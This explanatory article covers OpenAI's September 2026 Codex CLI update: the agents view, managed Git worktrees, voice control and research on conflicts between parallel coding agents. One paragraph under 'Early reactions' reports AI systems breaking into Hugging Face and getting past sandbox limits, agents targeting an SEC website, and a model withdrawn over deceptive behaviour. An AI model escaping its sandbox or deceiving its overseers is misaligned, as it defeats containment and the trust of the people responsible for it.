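# The September 2026 Codex CLI update: voice control, the agents view and supervising several coding agents

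## What did OpenAI change in Codex CLI in September 2026?

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A coding agent is an AI model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands until it has finished a task. CLI stands for command-line interface, which distinguishes the program from the versions of Codex that run in a desktop app, in a browser or on a phone. On 29 September 2026, at its annual developer conference DevDay, OpenAI announced a refresh of Codex CLI. Developers could now speak to the program, follow several tasks on one screen and have Codex set up a separate copy of the code for each agent. Most of the changes suit developers who run several agents at once.

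### One request, from prompt to diff

Suppose a developer maintains the code for a small web shop that promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A customer who spent exactly 50 euros has complained about a shipping charge. The developer opens a terminal in the shop's project folder, starts Codex and types a request to find out why an order of exactly 50 euros doesn't ship free, as it should, and to fix the problem.

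Codex sends this message to a model on OpenAI's servers, along with standing instructions and a description of the available actions. The model only produces text, and Codex carries out any actions on the developer's computer. Here the first reply is a command to search the project for the word "shipping". Codex runs it and sends back the output, which includes the filename `shipping.py`. The next reply is a command to print that file. Once the file's contents are in the conversation, the model can find the mistake: the code waives the charge only for orders above 50 euros, when it should also waive it for orders of exactly 50. The model writes an edit, and Codex applies it.

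Then comes the checking. Like most projects, the shop has tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The model issues the command that runs them. Had a test failed, the error message would have gone back to the model, and another round of editing would have followed. In this case every test passes, but none of them covers an order of exactly 50 euros, so the model adds one and runs the whole set again. The loop of reply, action and result stops when the model writes a closing message instead of another command. The developer can now read the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes:

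```diff
-    if order_total > 50:
+    if order_total >= 50:
         return 0
```

The minus sign marks the old line of code and the plus sign marks the new one. The extra test would appear below, with a plus sign at the start of each line. The developer can keep the change, discard it or type another message.

A repair this small takes a minute or so. A larger job can take hours, and the developer has nothing to type for most of that time, so people start a second job while the first one runs. OpenAI's own staff were doing this by the autumn of 2025. In an account of the work before that year's DevDay, OpenAI described employees working on several projects at once. Another employee, Kazuhiro Sera, used Codex to learn the code of two unfamiliar software kits, trace the causes of bugs, fix them and look for any that remained.

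Codex saves each conversation, with its history and settings, as a session, which OpenAI also calls a thread or a chat. A task is a piece of work that an agent does in a session, such as the shipping repair. An agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. For example, a subagent might search the rest of the shop's code for similar mistakes while the main agent fixes the first one.

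A command written by a model can delete files or send data elsewhere, so Codex runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits their access to files and the network. The default sandbox keeps an agent from editing files outside its workspace and from using the network. When an agent needs to do something its settings don't already allow, such as downloading a software library, Codex shows the developer an approval request and waits for an answer. This is a short interruption for a developer running one agent, but a developer running six may get a request from an agent whose work they last looked at half an hour ago.

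### The announcement of 29 September

The refresh was a minor item on a crowded day. In OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) the company spoke of more than 20 major announcements, among them Dots, a line of personal agents that stay on around the clock. 赛博禅心 (2026), in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, a Chinese write-up that counted 25 launches, gave Codex CLI half a line in its opening overview. A fuller list comes from the news site DoNews, where 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI Codex CLI 升级支持语音对话，更新终端界面*, reported these changes:

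- Developers can hold a spoken conversation with Codex to start a task and to steer it, that is, to give new instructions while the agent is still working.
- A new `/agents` view lets a developer divide work among several agents and keep track of their progress. (Commands that begin with a slash control the program and do not instruct the model.)
- Codex has built-in support for worktrees, extra working copies of a project that keep agents out of each other's files.
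- Editing a prompt and resuming an old session are easier.
- The terminal interface has a cleaner look, meant to keep long sessions readable.

The update went to every plan, unlike other launches that day. Dots began with the Pro and Business Premium subscriptions, according to 赛博禅心, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in its release notes that a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, would reach Codex gradually, with Pro users first. Plans also differ in how much use they allow, which matters more to people who run several agents at once. 赛博禅心 put the allowance of a new 500-dollar plan at 25 times that of Plus.

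OpenAI's Codex demonstrations on stage were more visual than a terminal session. Engadget's live blog, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), describes Codex creating a 3D space game, rewriting a flight journal app in the programming language Rust, and trying to make a small robot quack, though the result sounded more like a bark. OpenAI had also scheduled a separate session on what was new in Codex across the CLI, the app and the web, with live demonstrations of how developers could move from delegating single tasks to delegating whole problems.

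Two other announcements are easy to confuse with the refresh. The first is a new code review experience, which appeared in the ChatGPT desktop app on the same day. 赛博禅心 mentioned it in the same line as the CLI changes, but as an addition to the desktop product, and Codex CLI has a separate command called `codex review`. The second is reusable cloud environments. Shivam (2026) explained in *OpenAI DevDay 2026* that each cloud task gets an isolated environment, which contains the project's code, tools and dependencies and keeps running while the developer's computer sleeps.

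### The release behind the announcement

杨 gives no version number for the refresh, but its release can be roughly dated. OpenAI develops Codex CLI in public on GitHub, a site for hosting and reviewing code, so outsiders can see features before the company announces them. According to *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026* (2026), a developer's log of the project, OpenAI merged five pull requests that day, including the code that creates managed worktrees and a voice component for different operating systems. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging accepts it into the main version.) Ordinary users get merged code only when it goes out in a release, so the release that completed the announced set most likely came out between 2 and 29 September.

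The agents view must have arrived in a version earlier than 0.165.0, which OpenAI published on 27 October. The notes for 0.165.0 in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) already include an improvement to the "agent command center", the release notes' name for the agents view. Version 0.167.0, dated 5 November, added another way to open the view and marks for unread results. Its summary presents the command center as the headline addition, so readers could easily mistake the view for a November feature.

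Version numbers are of little help in identifying a Codex CLI update because releases are so frequent. Releasebot lists nine between 27 October and 18 November alone, and oaoage's *Codex CLI 0.172.0* (2026) dates version 0.172.0 to 24 November. The desktop app has its own numbering, with versions such as 26.1027, so a change in the app's notes is not evidence of a change in the CLI. At DevDay, OpenAI grouped under one heading several pieces of work that had been under way for months.

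### What was new that day

Resuming a session was the oldest feature in the update. The September 2025 release notes for version 0.36.0, *github openai/codex rust-v0.36.0*, list a `codex resume` command that reopens old conversations. OpenAI announced an improvement to it a year later.

Codex CLI had voice input before September. The release notes in *codex cli* show that version 0.105.0, released on 25 February 2026, let developers dictate a prompt by holding down the spacebar. The feature only turned speech into a written prompt, and OpenAI described it as still under development and left it off by default. *ChatGPT Voice Meets Codex* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt the voice code a month later around a live audio connection with two modes, one for transcription and one for conversation.

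Accounts of what came next are hard to reconcile. *OpenAI's April 2026 updates* (2026), a news digest, reports that a spring release removed voice transcription entirely, but *ChatGPT Voice Meets Codex*, written in July, still describes a spacebar control in the terminal. OpenAI may have removed the feature and restored it, or the digest may have misread a technical change. The July article is far more detailed and is the better guide. Either way, developers could experiment with speech in the terminal well before DevDay. The September announcement made speech a regular feature, which developers could use to direct a task as well as to dictate the first message.

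Codex CLI gained built-in support for worktrees in a change merged on 2 September 2026, less than four weeks before OpenAI presented it. Worktrees are a feature of Git, the program most developers use to keep the history of their code, and Git had offered them for years. *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026* points out that developers who wanted one worktree per agent in Codex CLI previously had to write their own scripts around Git's command.

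The agents view is arguably the most novel of the changes, at least in the terminal, though it builds on older features. Subagents had become generally available by late March, according to *Codex CLI in 2026* (2026), and the April digest mentions a fix to an `/agent` command that listed them. On 2 February, OpenAI had also released a Mac app that it called a command center for managing several coding agents in parallel, with isolated worktrees and diffs to review, according to the note reproduced in devicebase's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026). Something comparable reached the terminal almost eight months later.

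OpenAI had been reworking the interface in stages, and the September redesign continued that work. The February release that introduced dictation also added colour highlighting for code and diffs and a choice of themes, and the spring release ended a split between an old and a new version of the terminal display.

### Early reactions

Before the announcement, *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026* judged that none of the five changes merged that day was a headline feature in the marketing sense, but that each solved a problem practitioners regularly ran into. OpenAI evidently disagreed with the first point in its marketing. The second comes from someone who followed the code closely, but it is based on reading the changes rather than on weeks of using them.

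Reactions on the day were mostly to the conference as a whole. 赛博禅心 was delighted with it and said "wow" to the Codex desktop app coming to Linux. One Engadget live blogger called the presentation "polished, clean and oh-so-soulless" and likened it to a copy of a copy of older technology events. Another found the idea of developing apps for an emulated iPhone on the screen more interesting than anything OpenAI had shown.

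The developer Simon Willison, who attended with a free ticket from OpenAI, had a more practical complaint. In *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had tried to build a photo tool for his blog with Codex Cloud, on his phone on the way to the venue, but ran into problems and switched to Claude Code for web, a rival product from Anthropic. This was one person's experience with a different part of Codex, and it has no bearing on the quality of the terminal program. It does show how easily a developer can switch to a competing agent in the browser.

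Engadget also came to the event with a more serious worry, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had then admitted to several other incidents in which its systems got past their sandbox restrictions, including one in which autonomous agents targeted a US Securities and Exchange Commission website. The day before DevDay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was thus inviting developers to run more agents at once, with less attention for each, soon after it had failed to contain some of its own.

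## How does the agents view show and switch between running tasks?

The agents view is a full-screen list of a developer's Codex tasks. It shows which tasks are running, waiting for an answer or finished, and the developer can open, stop or start tasks from it. *Codex CLI Guide 2026* (Crosley, 2026) traces the view to version 0.149.0, released on 20 August 2026, almost six weeks before OpenAI presented it as new at DevDay.

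### Opening the view and reading it

Developers can open the agents view by typing `codex agents` at the shell prompt or `/agents` inside a session. *Codex CLI v0.149.0* (Vaughan, 2026) also gives a keyboard shortcut, Alt+A, which developers can change in Codex's settings file.

According to a tutorial on the technology site Habr, the August version of the agents view groups tasks by the folder they work in and shows each one's name, state and recent activity. A task marked "Need input" can't continue until the developer answers a question or gives permission. "Working" means the agent is busy, and the developer can usually leave it alone. "Ready" means the agent has finished its current step, so the developer should read the result and decide what comes next.

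A task can be marked "Ready" even if its code is wrong. In the shipping repair described earlier, the task would count as ready once the model had written its closing message, so the developer would still have to read the diff. The label also didn't show which results the developer had already read. On 5 November, version 0.167.0 began marking unread results in the agents view and in the session picker, the list from which developers reopen saved sessions.

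### Entering, steering and stopping a task

The arrow keys move through the list and Enter opens the selected task. In Habr's walkthrough, Ctrl+F searches, Ctrl+S changes the grouping, Ctrl+R renames a task and Ctrl+X stops it. In October, version 0.163.0 made Ctrl+X the default first key for several two-key shortcuts, so the stop command may have changed. A line at the bottom of the screen lists the current keys and is worth checking before stopping a task.

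When a developer opens a task, they see its conversation and can type a message to Codex in the text box, called the composer. Since version 0.162.0, released on 8 October, a message sent while the model is responding interrupts the response by default. Earlier versions held the message until the response was complete. The change lets developers redirect the agent sooner, but someone who only wanted to add a remark for later may now interrupt it by mistake.

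Switching between tasks also exposed some bugs. Crosley's notes on version 0.163.0 include a fix that sends the answer to a pending prompt back to the session the prompt came from. According to the release notes collected by Releasebot, version 0.168.0 fixed a bug on 12 November that could stop steering messages from reaching a long-running task after the developer had switched back to it.

The developer can also send a message without opening the task. `codex queue`, which arrived in the same August release, takes a session name and the message. Habr warns that a busy session may accept the message but act on it only when it reaches a safe point, so this is a poor way to stop an agent that is about to do damage. It works better for adding requirements or for use in scripts. Vaughan's example is an automated build that passes instructions to an agent already familiar with the project.

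Task names matter more here than in an ordinary terminal session because `codex queue` needs the exact name and duplicate names cause confusion. Habr therefore recommends short, unique names. Scripts can instead use the session's permanent identifier, which `/status` displays.

### Three tasks on one project

Suppose the developer of the web shop now wants three things: discount codes, clearer order emails and more tests for the checkout. The developer opens the agents view, starts a task for each, and renames them `discount-codes`, `order-emails` and `checkout-tests`. Each task gets its own worktree. Twenty minutes later the list might look like this, in simplified form:

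```text
web-shop
  discount-codes   Need input       Does free shipping depend on the
                                    price before or after the discount?
  order-emails     Ready (unread)   Rewrote the email template
  checkout-tests   Working          Running the tests
```

The developer opens `discount-codes` first because that agent can't continue without an answer. It asks whether a 55-euro order with a 10-euro discount should still ship free, which is a decision for the shop's owner, not a programmer. The developer replies that the price after the discount counts, so this customer pays for shipping. The agent then resumes its work.

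Typing `/agents` brings back the list. The developer opens `order-emails`, reads the diff and finds that the new template has dropped the order number. They ask the agent to put it back, so that task is working again too.

The third task needs no attention, but the developer has thought of another case to test. From any terminal window, this command delivers it:

```bash
codex queue --thread "checkout-tests" \
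  --message "Also test a checkout with an empty basket."
```

The developer also wants tests for the discount codes, but those have to wait because the code that handles them doesn't exist yet in the worktree where `checkout-tests` is running. The day after the agents view was released, Vaughan (2026) pointed out in *The Codex Agents Dashboard* that the view had no way to record that one task depends on another, so the developer has to remember the connection.

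With three terminal tabs, the developer would start the same work in three separate Codex sessions and see only one conversation at a time. The question about discounts would go unanswered until the developer looked at its tab, so someone who checked every ten minutes could leave the agent idle for almost that long. *The codex agents Dashboard* (Vaughan, 2026) described people in this position as having to remember which tab held which session, while finished agents sat idle unnoticed.

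Tabs can do a little more than that description suggests. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* shows that by May 2026 developers could already use the `/title` command to put a session's status and progress in its tab title. Terminal notifications can also alert them to an approval request. With three well-labelled tabs, a developer would know most of what the list shows. The agents view becomes more useful as the number of tasks grows, as they spread over several projects, or when a task no longer has a tab.

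### Do tasks keep running when the terminal closes?

A task can run without a tab because Codex can split its work between two programs. The terminal interface displays the conversation and takes the developer's input, while a background server, which the release notes call the app-server daemon, hosts the sessions. According to Habr, the agents view shows those sessions directly rather than creating a second copy of them.

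A task on the background server should therefore continue when the developer closes the terminal, though this is an inference from three details of the design. A terminal session that loses its connection to the server can reconnect with unsent drafts intact. Version 0.157.1 fixed a Windows fault involving a server that kept running after the program that launched it had exited. Codex also warns about work that could be interrupted when a developer restarts the server with the `/daemon` command, which implies that the work runs there. Before starting an overnight job, a developer can test this by closing the terminal during a trivial task and reopening the view.

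The server runs on the developer's own computer, so it stops when the computer shuts down. Work that has to continue while the computer is off should run in one of OpenAI's cloud environments.

Since version 0.157.0, released on 25 September, Codex has started the background server automatically for most interactive sessions. According to Crosley, the exceptions are sessions where the developer adds `--no-daemon`, chooses a saved group of settings with `--profile`, runs an open model with `--oss` or changes most individual settings at launch. These sessions depend on the terminal that started them, so a developer who uses a profile might close the window expecting the task to continue, and find later that it stopped.

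Such sessions may also be missing from the agents view. If the list is empty, Habr recommends checking that the view and the sessions use the same server and the same user account on the computer, then running `codex doctor`, which looks for faults. If a server is already running with settings that don't match a new session's, Codex offers to restart the server, continue without it or cancel.

Since version 0.167.0, developers have also been able to open the view without the background server by typing `codex agents --no-daemon`. This suits people who don't want a program running all the time on their machine. Tasks they start this way presumably end when they close the view.

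### Tasks, subagents and the older `/agent` command

Codex also has a command called `/agent`, without the "s", which is older than the agents view. It shows the subagents of the current session, whereas `/agents` shows the developer's tasks across sessions. OpenAI's documentation describes `/agent` as a way to inspect a subagent's conversation or continue work there.

In Vaughan's account of the August release, the difference between tasks and subagents is who starts them. The developer starts a task, reads its result and decides what to do next. A model starts a subagent and has tools to message it, wait for it and close it. If the agent building the discount codes started a subagent to find every place where the shop calculates a price, the subagent would report to that agent, and the developer might never read the subagent's conversation.

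The developer can run order emails and checkout tests as separate tasks because they have little to do with each other. A subagent is better for a code search whose results the main agent needs for an edit, because the main agent can wait for them and then use them. The agents view keeps its list short by showing subagents as part of the session they belong to. The developer can see whether a session has active subagents without opening it.

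By default, Codex allows six subagents at a time across a session and all its descendants, and subagents can't start further subagents. Vaughan's claim that tasks started from the view count towards the same limit is doubtful, because there is no obvious reason for a limit on agents within one session to apply to separate sessions. The article also came out one day after the release and relied partly on the release notes.

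Tasks and subagents have also become harder to tell apart. Crosley notes that version 0.150.0, released a week after the agents view, let agents read, create and message tasks. A task in the list may therefore come from another agent rather than the developer.

### What OpenAI added after August

OpenAI has changed the view in most months since its release. The dates below come from Crosley up to 8 October and from Releasebot after that.

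| Version | Date in 2026 | Change to the agents view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.149.0 | 20 August | First release |
| 0.155.0 | 17 September | Developers can hide, archive and delete sessions that use worktrees |
| 0.156.0 | 22 September | Developers can create worktree sessions from the view |
| 0.160.0 | 1 October | A "Show more" row loads older tasks, ten at a time |
| 0.162.0 | 8 October | The P key pins a task to a separate group |
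| 0.165.0 | 27 October | Directory grouping helps developers find sessions across linked worktrees |
| 0.167.0 | 5 November | Marks for unread results; `--no-daemon` option |
| 0.169.0 | 13 November | Search covers older tasks by name, start of the prompt or folder |

The October notes list directory grouping as an addition, although Habr's August tutorial already describes tasks grouped by folder. The most likely explanation is that the later change concerned worktrees. Each worktree has its own folder, so grouping by folder alone would have put three tasks on the web shop under three headings.

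Most of the other additions help developers find a task in a long list. Vaughan complained in August that completed tasks disappeared from the view, and the "Show more" row and the wider search mostly fix that. Two other complaints were that the view didn't show the dependencies between tasks or the time and money each task had used. Neither of these appears among the new features of versions 0.165.0 to 0.170.0. A developer can see a session's estimated cost with `/status`, but only by opening the session.

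OpenAI has also been connecting the terminal to tasks that run elsewhere. Vaughan found in August that the agents view covered only the local machine. Since version 0.167.0, developers have been able to use the session picker to switch between connected servers without losing unsent drafts. Version 0.169.0 extended an optional connection to Codex Cloud on macOS and Linux. Developers who turn it on can send images to a cloud conversation, choose its model, and archive or restore it without leaving the terminal. Version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, made the connection recover better after interruptions.

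Codex still doesn't show every task in one list. Crosley's guide, last updated at the start of November, classed Codex Cloud in the terminal as experimental. It also listed `tui_multi_backend`, an unfinished feature that was off by default. The name suggests that OpenAI was working on an interface that could handle several servers at once.

### The desktop app and Claude Code

The name "agent command center" goes back to the Codex desktop app of 2 February. When it announced the app, OpenAI argued that existing code editors and terminal tools were not built to direct and supervise agents at scale. The app gave each agent its own conversation, grouped the conversations by project, and let the developer comment on a diff beside the conversation that produced it. Techzine's *OpenAI launches macOS app for agentic software development* describes another feature, Automations, which ran tasks on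 a schedule and queued the results for the developer to read later.

OpenAI's terminal program gained a comparable overview six and a half months later, which weakens the argument that the work needed a separate app. The app still had advantages that are hard to reproduce in text, especially for reading and commenting on changes. From June, developers who wanted those advantages could move a terminal session to the desktop with the `/app` command. According to News Anyway's *ChatGPT Work Tips for Agentic AI Projects* (2026), OpenAI merged the Codex app into a single ChatGPT desktop app on 9 July.

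Anthropic had a terminal view of independent tasks at least two months before OpenAI. *The Grammar of Coding Agents* (2026), which compares five families of coding agent as they stood on 19 June, lists an agent view in Claude Code for managing several background sessions, opened by typing `claude agents`. For Codex, it lists only the `/agent` command for subagents. The comparison gives no launch date for Claude Code's view, so it doesn't show whether that view or the Codex desktop app came first.

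In June, Claude Code's version already let developers type `@` to choose a particular agent or a neighbouring project, or `#` and a number to find the session working on an existing pull request. By then, GitHub's Copilot CLI also had a `/tasks` command for inspecting agents, and the code editor Cursor had an Agents Window for running several local agents. For developers who used only Codex CLI, the August release replaced a collection of tabs, scripts and third-party dashboards. Those who also used Claude Code would have recognised both the idea and the command that opened the view.

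## How can several agents change the same code without overwriting each other?

Two agents that edit the same folder can undo each other's work. If the web shop's developer ran `discount-codes` and `order-emails` directly in the project folder, both agents might need to change `checkout.py`. Both read the file, then the first adds the discount calculation and saves. If the second then rewrites the whole file from the version it read earlier, the discount calculation disappears and neither agent gets an error.

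Half-finished work causes trouble too. For example, the first agent may have renamed a function but not yet updated the code that calls it when the second agent runs the tests. The tests fail, so the second agent looks for a mistake in its own email code or tries to fix the first agent's unfinished work. Even if both agents finish, the developer gets one diff that mixes the two jobs. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises developers not to let two sessions modify the same files. Worktrees give each agent its own copy of the files.

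### What a Git worktree shares and separates

Git stores a project's history as a series of commits, each a saved version of the project's files. A branch is a named line of commits. The developer can build discount codes on one branch while the `main` branch stays as it is. A project normally has one folder of files, which Git rewrites whenever someone switches branches. This would disrupt an agent in the middle of a task there.

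Each worktree has its own current branch as well as its own files, but all of a project's worktrees share one history, so a commit from one is immediately available in the others. Copying the whole repository for each agent would also keep the agents apart, but as Keck-Warren (2026), in *How to run multiple AI agents in parallel with git worktrees*, points out, this wastes disk space on duplicate histories. Three commands cover the basics:

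```bash
git worktree add ../shop-discounts -b discount-codes main
git worktree list
git worktree remove ../shop-discounts
```

The first command creates a folder called `shop-discounts` next to the project, with a new branch that starts from `main`. The second lists the project's worktrees, and the third deletes the folder. The branch and its commits remain, so the developer can still merge them into `main`.

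A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks. Developers usually set Git to ignore downloaded libraries and the `.env` file, which often holds passwords and other local settings, so these will be missing. Keck-Warren therefore recommends setting up the environment from scratch in each new worktree, preferably with a script. Otherwise an agent may spend its first minutes working out why the shop won't start.

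### What Codex automates

According to *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026*, Codex creates a worktree from the current commit or another starting point, checks the destination folder before writing to it, and cleans up if a step fails. It also keeps the project's hooks (scripts that Git runs at set moments, such as before a commit) from interfering with the setup. Doing this by hand requires knowing which Git settings to suppress.

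The same log describes the result as compatible with the desktop app, so the app's rules in OpenAI's *Worktrees* are a reasonable guide to the terminal, though details such as limits may differ. In the app, Codex puts its worktrees in a `worktrees` folder inside Codex's home folder (normally `~/.codex`), and developers can't choose another location.

They don't need to name a branch either. Codex leaves each worktree in what Git calls a detached HEAD state, meaning the folder holds the files of a particular commit but isn't on any branch. This avoids cluttering the repository with temporary branches. It also avoids Git's restriction against checking out the same branch in two worktrees, which exists because commits from both would move the branch in different directions. Before keeping an agent's work, the developer should create a branch for it, since commits that aren't on a branch are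 easy to lose.

If a developer using the desktop app creates a worktree from a branch with uncommitted changes, Codex copies those changes into it. *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026* describes only creating a worktree from a commit, so a terminal user should commit any work the agent needs, or run `git status` in the new worktree to see whether the changes arrived.

Old worktrees can take up a lot of disk space, because each has its own libraries and build files. In *Agent Git worktrees eat your disk; residue-cli clears safe ones*, a developer reports 14.8 GB of worktrees in one project. The Codex app keeps the 15 most recent managed worktrees by default and deletes older ones, except those with a pinned conversation or a task still in progress. Archiving a conversation also deletes its worktree. Codex saves a snapshot first and offers to restore it if the user reopens the conversation.

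Deleting a worktree by hand is riskier. `git worktree remove` normally stops if the folder contains modified or untracked files, but not if it contains only ignored ones. The developer with the 14.8 GB tested this and lost a `.env` file without warning. That developer also makes a cleanup tool, but anyone can repeat the test in a minute. OpenAI doesn't say whether Codex's snapshots include ignored files, so it's best to keep another copy of anything important.

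### Trying two fixes for one bug

The `/fork` command starts a new session with a copy of the current conversation. On its own, it doesn't copy the project's files, so two forks in one folder can overwrite each other's changes, as any two agents can. *The Three Parallel-Work Primitives in Codex CLI* (2026) called this the most common mistake with `/fork`. The article, published in July, recommended creating worktrees by hand and starting Codex in each, but its example commands started fresh sessions, so the agents would have lacked the earlier conversation. Forking into a managed worktree provides both the conversation and a separate checkout.

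This is useful when a bug has more than one plausible fix. Some customers of the web shop have paid twice for one order. In a first session, Codex finds that clicking "Pay" twice sends two payment requests, and it writes a test that sends the same request twice and expects a single charge. The test fails, as it should before the fix. The developer commits the test and then forks the session into two worktrees, with a different instruction for each:

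- In `pay-button`, Codex is to disable the button after the first click.
- In `order-number`, Codex is to give each order a number and have the server reject a second charge for the same number.

Neither agent has to investigate the bug again, because both have the earlier findings in their conversation. When they finish, the developer runs `git diff main` and the full set of tests in each worktree. The results might look like this:

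| | `pay-button` | `order-number` |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the diff | 6 lines in one file | 41 lines in three files |
| Existing tests | Pass | Pass |
| Same request sent twice | Fails | Passes |

The smaller diff is tempting, but it only prevents double clicks. A browser that resends a request after a lost connection could still charge the customer twice. The developer therefore keeps the second fix, by putting it on a branch and merging that branch into the main project:

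```bash
# In the order-number worktree
git switch -c charge-once
git add .
git commit -m "Charge each order only once"

# In the main project folder, on the main branch
git merge charge-once
```

The developer then archives the other session. Its changes never touched the main folder, so the developer has nothing to undo, but the discarded fix still counts toward usage.

A fork also copies any mistakes from the original session. If the first agent had traced the problem to the wrong part of the code, both agents would have started from that wrong diagnosis. A developer who doubts the diagnosis would do better to start a fresh session in the second worktree.

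### What the agents still share

Worktrees separate files, but the agents still run on the same computer. The first problem is often ports, the numbered addresses where programs accept connections. If two agents start the shop on port 8000, the second copy usually fails to start. Worse, the second agent's tests may connect to the first agent's copy and test the wrong code.

A shared database can mislead agents in a similar way. One agent's tests might delete all orders while another agent is counting them, or one agent might add a column that the other's code can't handle. The agents may also share caches outside the project folder, such as downloaded libraries. *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work* (Popular AI, 2026) adds credentials and commands that act outside the worktree to this list. An agent that can use the shop's real payment key can do damage from any folder,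 limited only by its sandbox and permissions.

Popular AI recommends separate test data and restricted permissions, plus containers for agents that need their own services. A container is an isolated environment that gives programs their own files and network ports. For a small shop, giving each worktree its own port and test database may be enough.

### When finished changes collide

When OpenAI (2026) launched the desktop app, it wrote that worktrees let several agents work on one project "without conflicts". This is true while the agents are writing, but conflicts can still appear when the developer merges the results. Git automatically combines edits to different parts of a file. If both versions changed the same part, Git presents a merge conflict for someone to resolve, as *Merge-Bench* (2026) explains.

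In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) measured how often coding agents' changes conflict, using 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 projects. Codex opened almost two thirds of them. About 79% of the pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. The researchers sampled 747 such pairs, one per project, and had Git try to merge the two changes in each. They could test 716 pairs. Pairs from the same product, such as two Codex pull requests, conflicted in 119 of 601 cases (19.8%), while pairs from different products conflicted in 48 of 115 (41.7%).

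The lower figure is more relevant to someone who runs several Codex agents, and it covers 99.5% of the overlapping pairs in the data. The gap doesn't prove that mixing products causes conflicts, because the two groups came from different projects. The 19.8% figure also doesn't predict the conflict rate for one developer who deliberately gives agents unrelated tasks.

Many of the conflicts involved whole files. For about 27% of the conflicting files, one agent had deleted the file and the other had changed it. For another 15%, both agents had created the file with different contents.

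Ogenrwot and Businge studied a related problem in *AgenticFlict* (2026), testing single agent pull requests against the branch they were meant to merge into. Xu and colleagues report that 27.67% conflicted. Larger pull requests conflicted more often, which is a reason to give agents small tasks and merge the results promptly.

Two agents' changes can conflict even when their goals are compatible. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperation between two coding agents, uses pairs of features that can exist together but require changes to overlapping code. In 77.3% of its tasks, even the reference solutions conflict with each other.

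### Changes that merge cleanly but don't work together

Git compares text, so it can't detect changes that contradict each other in meaning. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that could come from the web shop. One agent caches recent prices to speed up lookups, and makes the existing update function clear the old price from the cache. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Both changes work separately and merge without a conflict. But when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the shop still shows 100, because that function doesn't clear the cache.

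To study such failures, Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on each change alone and on the changes combined, and counted only the failures that combining them introduced. One experiment used 12 functions from Django, a framework for building websites. A script renamed each function, added a required input or changed the type of its result, while an agent that couldn't see the change wrote code that used the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs.

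They got a very different result with tasks from Django's real history. Agents worked separately on 417 pairs of past pull requests, where both pull requests in a pair had edited at least one of the same files. Only one of 834 runs produced a failure of this kind. An earlier count was much higher, mainly because the researchers had not run the same tests in every condition.

The first experiment shows that an agent almost always fails if another agent changes a function it depends on and nobody tells it. The second suggests that such incompatibilities were rare in the historical tasks, but developers had already reviewed those pull requests and may have removed them. The selection also excluded pairs that had textual conflicts. As Xia and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unknown how often agents contradict each other in ordinary unreviewed work.

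Giving an agent a short description of the other change helped considerably, with 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeding. But the description was accurate and the change was already complete, whereas agents working at the same time may have only plans or unfinished code to share.

The web shop's developer can come close to those conditions by merging one task at a time. If `discount-codes` changes how the shop calculates a total, the developer can merge it first, bring the new code into the `checkout-tests` worktree and tell that agent what changed. Rerunning all the tests after each merge will catch remaining contradictions only where a test covers the combination. The price error above would go unnoticed unless a test looked up a price, changed it with the new function and looked it up again.

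Some conflicts arise because nobody has made a design decision. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes two agents changing the same command, one to let users select fields and the other to make the output compact. Both agents assign their new option to the same position in the command. The command could support both features, but only if someone notices the clash and gives each feature its own option.

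*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes dealing with such clashes before agents write any code. Each agent would declare what it intends to change, and a separate program would check the declarations for incompatible plans before allowing the edits. This could save agents time on work that won't fit together, if they can predict which parts of the code they will need to change.

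## How does a developer direct Codex by voice?

Developers can dictate prompts to Codex or hold a spoken conversation with it. Dictation turns their words into text in the composer, where they can correct it before sending. In a conversation, which `/voice` opens in the terminal, Codex acts on the request straight away and reports back aloud. OpenAI's *Using voice*, a guide to the desktop app, recommends dictation for people who only want a written prompt and conversation for those who want to keep talking while Codex works.

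Suppose the web shop's developer asks for the delivery date to appear in order emails, and the software mistakes "delivery date" for "delivery rate". With dictation, the developer sees the wrong word and fixes it, but in a conversation the agent may already be looking for shipping prices by the time anyone notices. But the developer doesn't need to watch the screen during a conversation, and if Codex asks which date to use, they can answer aloud.

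Both kinds of speech produce text, but a conversation's transcript is less exact. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Voice* warns that transcripts may differ from what either side said, especially when people talk over the reply or there is background noise. A developer trying to find out why an agent did something odd therefore can't be sure that the transcript of their request matches what they said.

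### From the microphone to the transcript

A speech model handles the spoken conversation, and a separate coding model does the programming. Codex records sound from the microphone and sends it to OpenAI over a connection that stays open and can carry sound in both directions at once. When a request needs work on the computer, the speech model produces a function call, a structured message containing instructions for another program.

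According to *WebRTC Realtime Voice in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex's server in the April version received that message, a function call, over a second connection, put it through the normal approval process and returned the result to the conversation. Because this connection was separate from the one carrying sound, the developer could keep talking while Codex worked.

The coding agent then works as it would on a typed request. The speech model summarizes the outcome in a sentence or two. The text of the exchange stays in the session.

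OpenAI has changed the speech model several times. In February, a code change recorded in *Commit graph* switched dictation to `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe`, which only turns speech into text. Before July, live conversation in the terminal used `gpt-realtime-2`, according to *From WebRTC V2 to Realtime V3* (Vaughan, 2026). The model behind the September version is unclear because the November release notes mention only "realtime V3", the name of the voice system. One candidate is GPT-Live 1, which OpenAI made generally available to outside developers on 10 September, less than three weeks before DevDay.

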